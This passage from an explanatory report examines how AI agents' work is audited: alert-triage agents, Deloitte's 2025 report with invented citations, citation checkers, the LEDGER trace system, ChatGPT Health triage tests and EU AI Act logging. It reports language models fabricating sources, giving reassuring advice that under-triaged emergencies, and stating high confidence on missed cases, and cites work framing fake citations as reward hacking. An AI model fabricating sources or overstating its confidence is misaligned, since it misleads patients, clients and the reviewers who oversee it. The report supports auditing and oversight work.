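Agents in cybersecurity make a similar mistake. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that agents sorting security alerts often dismissed real attacks when they had retrieved no records at all. The paper's system, AIDA, never reached a final decision on an attack without retrieving any records. In a test on 1,247 alerts, it missed seven attacks. It also got empty search results in ten attack investigations and dismissed four of those attacks. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched in the wrong place. A bank could therefore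 require its agent to confirm the account and dates with a second query before closing an alert after an empty result.

Overall accuracy would hide this problem. If five alerts in 100 are genuine, an agent that closes all of them is right 95% of the time but misses every genuine case. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* therefore measures how many of the genuine cases a system escalates and how many of its escalations are genuine.

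A bank can look for wrongly closed alerts by having people reinvestigate a random sample, but the sample has to be large. If an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month and 50 of those closures are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. The bank would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake. The bank can also plant invented cases of money laundering among the real alerts and count how many the agent closes. This measures the miss rate directly, but only for kinds of crime that the bank has thought of.

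Information from outside the bank can reveal other mistakes. In Hong Kong, police and banks share details of suspicious accounts linked to crimes under investigation, and a separate platform lets banks exchange information with one another (HKMA, 2026). A bank could search its closed alerts for these accounts and, if it has kept the agent's traces, use them to find out what went wrong.

None of these checks helps if the monitoring software never produces an alert, because the agent won't see the payment. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges in 2024, prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring over six years.

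If banks had to keep full traces of closed alerts, they would hold the payments and explanations of mostly innocent people for years. A compliance officer who fears that a trace will later look bad may also file a report just to be safe, adding to the millions that investigators already have to sort through. Staff time is a weaker objection when an agent does the work, because the software produces its log as it runs. A bank could limit the intrusion by keeping the queries, date ranges and reasons for closure, with references to payment records that it must retain anyway.

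## Deloitte's 2025 compliance review with invented sources

A bank can check the figures in its agent's draft against its own payment data, but many compliance reports also cite outside sources such as laws, court judgments and academic work. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report citing several works that do not exist. Deloitte had used language models to prepare the citations. Nobody has shown that an AI agent was involved, but agents that research and write reports also produce citations, so those citations need the same checks.

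The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte was to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* explains that Deloitte had to find out whether the rules in the system's code could be traced back to law and policy.

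Deloitte delivered a short statement in June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes the work as advisory and says it was not done under Australian auditing and assurance standards, so the work was not an audit, despite the title.

### The errors and who found them

Emails DEWR later released show that an official noticed broken links in footnotes 1, 9 and 11 on 1 July and listed them as formatting issues. The department later found that the sources behind those links were real. The footnotes to an invented book had no links, so checking for broken links did not expose it.

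Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read in Deloitte's report that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book. He had never heard of it, and its subject was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the media, and a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department questions on 22 and 27 August.

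| What the report cited | What the journalist found |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Crawford on welfare administration | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
| A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | The article is real but has a different title |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in *Amato*, a case about automated welfare debts | The orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs |
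| The official case number of *Amato* | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |

The department then checked the references line by line and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review, many for small faults such as a wrong year. The manual check was inconsistent. Five footnotes gave the wrong number for the same Ombudsman's report, but the checker flagged three and marked the other two "Accurate". A program that grouped identical references would have marked all five the same way.

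### What Deloitte used AI for

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance has released. DEWR had agreed to one use, a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on DEWR's own cloud system and helped to analyse code. Before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house platform built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models, for two publishing tasks. The team had them shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and complete its source list and draft citations in the correct style. Staff reviewed MyAssist's output and corrected some errors but missed others.

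A simple program could have compared the finished citations with the source list and flagged every title missing from it. Without the list and the models' output, an outsider cannot tell whether a model invented Crawford's book or the draft already contained it.

Deloitte told the finance department that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR objected that Deloitte had never told it generative AI was responsible, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte repaid it. The repayment was less than a quarter of the contract's value (Australian Greens, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025).

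The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. Its methodology section discloses the code-analysis tool that the department had approved, but the changes listed in Deloitte's letter do not include a disclosure that ChatGPT or MyAssist was used for citations. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to correct it further, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

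### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the technical findings, because an invented law book does not change what the department's code does. A few footnotes also cite interviews and internal documents held on file, but outside readers cannot check them.

Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list, but five weeks later it also corrected the summary of *Amato* in the main text. The replacement sources also raise doubts, because if a statement stays the same when its source changes, it was probably not based on that source. Deloitte replaced the invented book in six footnotes with one real book chapter, without page numbers, although the original footnotes had cited several different page ranges. It replaced Adams's supposed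 article on social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office.

### Similar cases in 2026

Other large consulting firms had similar problems in 2026. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the detection company GPTZero checked its 45 citations and found fabrications, according to Sherman (2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). PwC published reports on the Middle East that cited made-up sources, including a web address that ended in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). An Accenture paper allegedly contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

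These were published research papers, not regulated filings or audits. Anyone could look up their references. An auditor's working papers are usually private, so outsiders would be less likely to discover an invented source in them. According to Paoli, the UK's Financial Reporting Council warned in June 2025 that the largest accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI affected audit quality.

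### Three tests of a cited claim

A cited claim can fail because the source does not exist, because it does not support the claim, or because the report's conclusion does not follow from it.

| Test | Example from Deloitte's report | What a program can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | Crawford's book | Confirm most published works, but not prove that a missing one is fake |
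| Support: does the source contain what the report attributes to it? | The *Amato* quotation | Search for exact quotations reliably, and judge paraphrases with some errors |
| Inference: does the conclusion follow? | A recommendation that relies on Carney's article | Check calculations and fixed rules, but not most arguments |

The dispute over Carney's article shows why inference is the hardest to check. Deloitte cited the article when recommending that the department rebuild its system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte replied that Carney's concern is inflexible systems, and that modules would allow human assessment. Both sides could agree on the article's wording and still disagree about whether it supports the recommendation.

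#### Checking that a source exists

Programs check whether a cited source exists by searching bibliographic databases for its title and authors. The pipeline in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) matched 95.1% of references to a known work. Some of the rest were real works that the search missed, as also happened before language models came into use. The researchers therefore counted as fake only the increase in unmatched references above that earlier level. The increase began in 2023.

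A match is stronger evidence that a reference is real than a failed search is that it was invented. In a sample from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the 75 references that the program had confirmed were all real, but so were 8 of the 75 that it had classed as invented. A language model with web search checked the sample, so these counts may also contain errors.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), database checks did much worse, agreeing with human labels on only 46% of a sample. One reason is that the labels also covered whether a real work supported the claim, which a database cannot show. The program also could not tell an invented work from one missing from its databases. Even its confirmations, which had been reliable on earlier data, were unreliable on this set.

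*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) assessed five citation-checking tools and found them useful for early warnings, but limited by incomplete databases and mistakes in reading the references. Incomplete databases would be a particular problem for compliance reports. Deloitte's footnotes cite statutes, speeches, government factsheets and private interview records, many of which an academic database would not contain.

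Asking a language model to check the references instead is unreliable. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search enabled on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. They averaged 38% accuracy, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The only model to do better than chance caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the valid ones. The test dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

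#### Checking that the source supports the claim

A program with the text of the *Amato* orders could have searched for the quotation and found it missing. A paraphrase is harder to check because its wording differs from the source. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum. The citation leads to a real textbook, which defines the series as an infinite sum. Ordinary code can confirm that the link works, but finding the contradiction requires a language model.

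*Averaging Bias* (2026) gives an idea of how often such a model is wrong. A person judged whether the source documents supported each of 492 sentences from a set of summaries. The verdicts of Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, differed from that person's on about 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the data. At that rate, checking the 141 footnotes in Deloitte's final report would produce 14 to 20 wrong verdicts. This is only a rough guide, because Qwen3-32B is fairly small and legal citations may be easier or harder to check than summaries. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends treating any single checker's verdict as uncertain because the task is hard even for strong models.

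A checker is more useful if it also points to the relevant passage. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a shared task in which programs must classify citations as direct support, overstatement, merely related or irrelevant, and identify the paragraphs behind each verdict. A reviewer can then read those paragraphs instead of the whole source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes to individual agents in a research system, but it checks only running text, and compliance reports often put their most important figures in tables.

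None of these results measures inference, so a person still has to judge whether most conclusions follow from their sources.

### How LEDGER links a claim to its evidence

These checks start from a finished citation. An agent's trace can also show which files the agent opened and what it did with them, but a reviewer may have to read hundreds of entries to find the ones behind a particular sentence. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that organises a trace around the agent's claims. Their prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and builds a graph (a network of linked items) as follows:

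1. While the agent works, LEDGER records the user's requests, the agent's messages, and its tool calls and their results. It also keeps an unaltered copy of the session transcript.
2. A conventional program sorts the transcript into records, each with a link to the original entry. It marks entries that it does not recognise instead of dropping them.
3. A second AI agent, the tracer, groups related records into "evidence nodes". A command and its output form one node, and a file, table or chart gets its own.
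4. The tracer groups these nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting data, running an analysis, checking the result or making a claim.
5. The tracer adds labelled links. A script "uses" a file and "produces" a table, a test "checks" a change, and a result "supports" a claim.

A reviewer can start from a claim, follow the links back to the evidence and open the original records. If an agent cited a book it had never opened, the reviewer should find no file behind the claim. Kim and colleagues want future versions to highlight unsupported claims.

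LEDGER was tested on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script failed because a piece of software was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final chart. In the other, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a software library. The function passed its first tests, but the agent then noticed that it mishandled missing points, fixed it and ran another test. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the function.

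These examples show that LEDGER can build a usable path from a claim to its evidence. Kim and colleagues did not run a user study, so the examples don't show that reviewers find more errors or work faster with it. They also did not measure how often the links are wrong. The records from the second step are reliable copies, but everything above them is the tracer's interpretation. A "supports" link is therefore a language model's judgment, with the same weakness as the automated checks of paraphrases.

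### One sentence of a compliance report

Suppose an agent at a bank writes: "In September 2026 the bank filed 194 of its 200 suspicious activity reports (97%) within the 30-day limit." All 200 reports name a suspect, so the 30-day limit applies to each. The bank and its files are fictitious. The path behind the sentence might look like this, starting from the claim:

```
CLAIM        194 of 200 reports (97%) met the 30-day limit
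   |         supported by
RESULT       On time: 194. Total: 200
   |         produced by
CALCULATION  Count the reports where filing date - opening date <= 30
   |         uses
FILE         september_reports.csv: 200 rows with the dates on which
             the bank detected the facts, opened the case and filed
```

A program can confirm that the file exists and has 200 rows, and it can repeat the calculation and get 194 again. But the calculation counts from the day an investigator opened the case, while the legal limit runs from the day the bank detected the relevant facts. Only 171 reports, or 85.5%, were on time when counted from the detection date.

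A reviewer could follow the graph to the faulty calculation in two steps, but the "supports" link would look the same whichever date the agent had used, so the reviewer has to know when the limit starts to spot the error. The bank could also write that rule into a program that would catch the same mistake every month.

Even the correct figure would not support a claim by the agent that the bank's reporting controls were effective. The file contains only reports the bank filed, so it has no row for a crime the bank missed because an agent wrongly closed the alert.

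## The tests of ChatGPT Health on emergency triage

No calculation can check advice on how soon a patient should see a doctor, so researchers compare it with doctors' ratings. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, February 2026) and found under-triage in 52% of emergencies. Under-triage means rating a condition as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent.

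ChatGPT Health is a part of ChatGPT where users can ask health questions and connect their medical data. It opened on 7 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI says that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). In the tests it only answered written questions and did not work as an agent. The results matter for agents because an agent can act on the same kind of rating, for example by booking an appointment. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that operate healthcare software.

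### How the test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. Three physicians, working separately from published guidelines, rated the urgency of the resulting 60 cases on four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
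- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The physicians agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled on a single triage level for half of the cases, the "clear" ones, and accepted either of two adjacent levels for the rest.

Each case had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. The team entered the resulting 960 prompts between 9 and 11 January, each in a new conversation. They instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. They also asked for a short explanation and a confidence percentage.

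### Where the errors fell

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale and worst at the two ends. The table covers the clear cases.

| Physicians' rating | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

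The headline figure is 33 errors in 64 answers. Those answers concern only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors. ChatGPT Health sent every ketoacidosis patient without test results to the emergency department, but told 5 of the 16 with test results to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

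After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of these answers right. Counting them with the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that is no better an estimate for real patients, because both figures depend on which conditions the researchers chose. Neither figure includes appendicitis or blood clots in the leg, because the physicians accepted both C and D for them.

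Including patients' test results raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy in the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing false alarms. Among patients who could safely stay at home, it over-triaged 95.3% of those without test results and 34.4% of those with them. It under-triaged emergencies slightly more often with test results than without, but the difference could be due to chance.

Remarks from friends and relatives made a difference only in borderline cases. In those cases, 13.3% of answers with such a remark gave a different recommendation from the basic version of the case, compared with 3.3% of answers without one. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of the borderline answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or immediately, under-triage was no more common with the remark, so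 the test does not show that a relative's opinion makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

### Answers that named the danger and advised waiting

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is low, carbon dioxide is slightly raised, and the patient can exhale at only about 60% of their best speed. Ramaswamy and colleagues read this as impending respiratory failure. One ChatGPT Health answer described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Another called the condition "unstable". Both recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

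In most of its five wrong answers on ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health named the condition and warned that it could get worse, but cited stable vital signs or the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that even mild ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes cases in which ChatGPT Health recognised dangerous findings but still reassured the patient. The description is fair, but the answers rarely contradict themselves outright. The study's supplement quotes ten explanations, five for each of two conditions. All ten weigh a warning sign against a reassuring one, and none gives a time that conflicts with the rating of 24 to 48 hours. A doctor can see that ChatGPT Health weighed the signs wrongly, but a patient would probably find the answer coherent. The explanation may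 also differ from what produced the rating.

### The dispute over the answer format

In March 2026 a group at Macquarie University in Australia replied that the exam-style format, rather than the models' ability, had caused the failures. They narrowed this claim after a second experiment, and the current version of their paper is titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

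Their original experiment used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the expected rating in 63.6% of answers under the exam-style instructions. They chose it in 70.1% when the messages were in a patient's style and came without those instructions. The group then changed only the answer format for one asthma case, with 25 runs per model in each format. When answering in prose, all five models recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, while the two Claude models still recommended it in all 25.

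This is strong evidence that the format can change a result, but the experiment did not repeat the Nature Medicine test. The ketoacidosis patient in the new scenarios was much more obviously ill, with vomiting, rapid breathing and three days without insulin. The 63.6% and 70.1% results also came from tests that differed in both the answer format and the general instructions to the models.

For the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the basic variant of each of the original 60 cases. They also had a language model rewrite the cases as a patient might describe them, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the group replaced eight that had altered the urgency or the content.

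| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accepted rating, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, requiring a letter answer led to fewer missed emergencies than allowing a prose answer, the opposite of the asthma result. The group now accepts that natural conversation does not "rescue" triage in general.

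Most of the 50% comes from how the group scored answers written in prose. When no test results were given, the typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. Two language models converted each answer to a letter and were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. They scored same-day advice as C, which counted as an error. A physician audited two of these answers and rated both as safe and C as appropriate.

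Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate depends on the format and the scoring. They concede that each format produced new answers, so the experiment cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Regardless of the scoring, telling someone with ketoacidosis to "go to the emergency department now" gets them to hospital sooner than telling them to take some readings and be seen today.

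### OpenAI's response and what remains of the finding

OpenAI welcomed outside research but objected that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company designed it for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single rating based on one message, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. Mount Sinai reported in its announcement that ChatGPT Health had 40 million daily users, but according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), that is the number who ask ChatGPT as a whole about health. OpenAI opened the service to US adults in July.

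The objection about conversations is reasonable. In the Macquarie rerun, 60% of prose answers made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Neither team let the patient reply. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their tidy, complete cases probably made the task easier than it is in real use, but they tested only one prompt template and had no data on real use.

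The 52% figure covers only two conditions, so it is not the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. Doctors also disagree about one of those conditions, asthma. The three physicians in the original study sent the asthma patient to the emergency department, but the physician who audited the Macquarie results did not think that was the only defensible answer.

Different systems gave different answers to the same prompts, so the format does not fully explain the results either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of each of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16, compared with 17 for ChatGPT Health. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* that the medical AI system OpenEvidence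 under-triaged 12.5% of the full set of emergencies.

ChatGPT Health's clearest remaining failure is the ketoacidosis case with test results. It advised waiting in 5 of 16 answers, while the six models in the rerun recommended the emergency department in all 42 of theirs, across every format. The comparison is inexact because the six models were tested only on the basic variant. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI did not offer it in their region.

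These results apply to ChatGPT Health as it was in January 2026, when it ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, according to the study's log. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that newer models are better at recognising when a situation may be urgent. Anyone investigating one patient's case would still need to know which version gave the advice.

### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

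Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots from eight companies on 112 psychiatric cases, mostly in March 2026. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. The four urgency levels were close to those in the ChatGPT Health study. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when measured against the majority view of a separate group of clinicians.

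Of the 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. The answer format mattered less than it had for asthma. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter, they still advised immediate assessment for 96.2% of emergencies.

Each chatbot also rated its own confidence, and the rating was high for 95.6% of all answers, including all 23 under-triaged emergencies. A nurse who reviewed only the answers with lower confidence would have read about 73 of them and found none of the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's confidence percentages were hardly more useful. They averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and even that small gap mostly reflected the difficulty of the cases. An operator can store these ratings in the trace but should not use them to decide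 which answers a person checks.

The chatbots' explanations for the psychiatric emergencies they missed resemble those for asthma. The chatbots often described a severe deterioration, then justified a less urgent rating on the grounds that a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was absent.

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard for suicidal users, a banner with the number of a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 cases. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message had no test results and in none when the message included normal results. The banner appeared in 17% of answers where the patient had thought of a method and in 20% where the patient had not, and one scenario in each group accounted for most of those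 appearances. Mount Sinai's description of the alerts as "inverted" relative to risk therefore overstates the evidence. The data support the simpler criticism that the banner appeared unpredictably.

The platform displays this banner below the model's answer. A trace that stored only the model's text would not show whether a suicidal user had seen the crisis line's number.

### What changes when real people describe the symptoms

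The psychiatric messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, but people seldom write like that. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain each received up to two of ten medical scenarios and had to decide what care they needed. Some could talk to one of three language models for as long as they liked, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

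| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. The experiment dates from autumn 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so current models may do better. But the main problem was in how people and models communicated, and a model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily solve it.

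Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more of it later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users included one in their final answers only about half as often.

Two users described the same bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that only the first user had written of "the worst headache I've ever had".

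A trace that summarised both messages as "severe headache" would remove the one difference that might explain the advice. This is a good reason to store the patient's own words, even though they are the most private part of the record. The words also show what the patient left out, which matters for deciding whether the system should have asked about it. They don't show what the patient understood or did afterwards.

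Doctors disagree about what patients should do in the meantime. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises against using public language models for diagnosis or triage. Robert Wachter, Ranji's colleague at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the models' advice is "substantially better than nothing". The British experiment does not settle this, because its control group had web search and so it did not compare the models with having no help.

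### One emergency and its trace

eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* describes a lawsuit in Florida in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung.

Suppose D. Reyes, aged 23, has type 1 diabetes and uses a clinic's AI agent, which can read test results and book appointments. Reyes and the clinic are fictitious, but the symptoms and results come from the ketoacidosis case in the Nature Medicine study. Reyes writes to the agent at 20:00 on a Tuesday. The agent replies that the results fit early ketoacidosis, but that Reyes looks stable and should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It books a visit for 10:00 on Thursday, but an ambulance takes Reyes to hospital on Wednesday night.

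Whatever the law requires of triage software, an inquiry would want the following items.

| Item in the trace | Reyes's case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own words | "Really thirsty, peeing a lot, a bit sick. Mum says it's just a bug" | Did Reyes mention the important symptoms? |
| Test results as the agent received them | Glucose 320 mg/dL, blood pH 7.31, raised ketones, with times and source | Did the agent have the right figures? |
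| Questions and replies | None | Could the agent have learned more by asking? |
| Model version and instructions | Model 5.1, instructions of 2 November | Which system should investigators test again? |
| The whole answer as displayed | Explanation, advice and any warning banner | What could Reyes have read? |
| Urgency rating and tool calls | C, and the Thursday booking | Did the booking match the advice? |
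| Later events | Ambulance on Wednesday at 23:40 | Did harm follow the advice? |

The last item is usually in another organisation's records, so the clinic has to arrange a link to those records before anything goes wrong. Investigators who suspected that the mother's remark had affected the advice could rerun the message without it. They would need many runs with and without the remark, because ChatGPT Health gave different advice on the same clinical facts across the study's variants.

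How much an automatic check could catch depends on what the agent wrote. The table compares the agent's actual explanation with two others it might have given alongside the same advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

| Explanation | What a program needs to find the error |
|---|---|
| "You need emergency treatment tonight" | Only the answer itself, because the two times conflict |
| "This fits early ketoacidosis" (the actual one) | A list of conditions that always need emergency care |
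| "Your blood sugar is high, probably from a missed dose" | Medical rules for interpreting the test results, or a doctor |

A program without medical knowledge could catch only one of these errors, a conflict between two times. The program could then hold back the answer and the booking until a nurse had read them. But none of the ten explanations quoted in the ChatGPT Health study has such a conflict, so this check would probably have caught few of the 33 errors. Checking for a list of conditions that included ketoacidosis would have caught more, since the word appears in four of the five explanations quoted for that condition. A list would not have helped with asthma, because many asthma attacks do not need hospital treatment.

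The check also has to handle conditional advice. "See a doctor tomorrow, but go to the emergency department if you start vomiting" mentions two levels of urgency but is consistent. A program that searched for the word "emergency" would flag a large share of sensible answers. Even the two language models in the Macquarie rerun, which were told to identify the main recommendation, disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style prose answers. The clinic could avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent write to the patient and also enter its main recommendation and any conditions in separate fields. A program could then compare the fields with each other and with the booking.

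If the explanation gave a missed dose as the cause, the explanation, answer and booking would all be consistent, and every entry in the trace could be accurate. Comparing the entries with each other would reveal no error. The clinic would need a clinical reference, either a guideline turned into rules or a doctor's own rating. It would also have to record which version it used, because doctors may disagree about the standard, as they did over the asthma patient.

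Even with a good reference, an inquiry can judge the agent's advice only on what the agent knew. If Reyes had not connected the test results and had mentioned only feeling sick, advice to rest at home might have been reasonable on those facts. The inquiry would still need to find out why the agent had not asked about diabetes.

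## What the law makes a hospital triage tool record

Investigators looking into D. Reyes's case would want the patient's words, the test results, the agent's answer and the agent's model version. No law now in force in the EU, the United States or England specifically requires a hospital to log all of these for an AI tool. The EU has passed a logging duty that comes close, but it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States and England rely mainly on older rules about access to health data and the safety of medical software.

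In this fictitious example, a manufacturer sells an AI agent that ranks the patients waiting in an emergency department. The agent reads the triage nurse's notes, looks up measurements and past illnesses in the hospital's record system, and reorders the waiting list. At 18:41 it ranks E. Novak, a 58-year-old with indigestion and an aching jaw, ninth of 14 patients. At 18:47 the nurse, L. Berg, recognises possible signs of a heart attack and moves Novak to second place. A test confirms the heart attack, and Novak recovers.

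Novak came to no harm, so nobody is likely to complain. But the agent may rank a similar patient ninth on a night when no nurse notices. To discover the problem, someone has to see both the original ranking and Berg's correction.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for logging high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hospital triage tool, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

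| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Manufacturer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Manufacturer | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the log to help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its daily operation. Novak's original ranking matters for the first of these purposes because ninth place could have delayed treatment. A log that held only the final order of the list would show Novak in second place and hide the problem.

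Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and not for triage. Those biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no equivalent requirement for a hospital to log who checked a triage ranking. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance page, wrongly presents the biometric list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

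For a general log, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends recording each use of the model with its context, identifying datasets by version, and numbering each model-building run. The record of each use would show what the agent read about Novak, and the dataset versions and run numbers would show how the manufacturer produced the model.

These records may not include Berg's correction, which Berg might have made on a whiteboard. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to comply when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs don't show. The argument goes beyond the wording of Article 12, but it fits Novak's case, where the nurse's correction is the best evidence that the ranking was wrong.

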